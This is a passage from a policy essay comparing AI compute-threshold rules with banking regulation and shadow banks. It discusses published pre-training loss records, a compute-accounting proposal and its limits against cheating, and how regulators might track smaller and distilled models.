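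Developers have recently begun to publish a little more. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of *pre-training loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. He proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing that company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan welcomed the exchange because laboratories rarely share such data, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore report the same loss for two models with very different abilities.

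In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose records closer to a bank's accounts. Each company would log the chip-hours and purpose of all its computing work in a database and publish totals. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without an agreed slowdown and 20% with one. They admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If they are right, an auditor could detect a large diversion of compute but could easily miss a small, efficient run that fell within that error.

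Standard accounts have limits, as banking history shows. Banks filed them throughout the conduit boom, but the rules let banks leave the conduits' assets out of their capital calculations. An AI reporting form would have the same weakness if it covered only models above the threshold.

### What remains of the comparison

A rule that covers only one part of a market can still change the rest of it. Seru (2019), a co-author of the mortgage study, argues that regulators have to analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together. For AI, that means analysing the effects on smaller developers and open-weight models whenever a law adds duties for frontier developers, even if the smaller developers have no duties themselves.

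Policies with other aims may matter more than the safety rule. In a later paper once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions to the market for existing loans, such as the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases, affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did. Chip export controls could similarly matter more than safety rules in AI. They already give Chinese developers reasons to distil, train abroad and publish weights, but no one has traced any of these choices to a compute threshold in a safety law.

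The comparison also holds for ties between what the rules cover and what they don't. Regulated banks backed most conduits, and many small models are derived from large ones. These ties don't make a large model's developer liable for the small ones, but they can help a regulator find them. It can ask a covered developer what it has distilled, licensed or published more easily than it can search for every small model.

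A model isn't a loan, and nobody has caught a developer dodging a threshold. Some readers will reject the comparison for these reasons, and they are good reasons to doubt that developers will rush to escape today's laws. But a capable model that falls below the threshold because it was trained efficiently is just as dangerous if its developer had never heard of the law. The regulator still has to find such models and get the power to act before someone publishes the weights, and most of the differences from banking make that harder.
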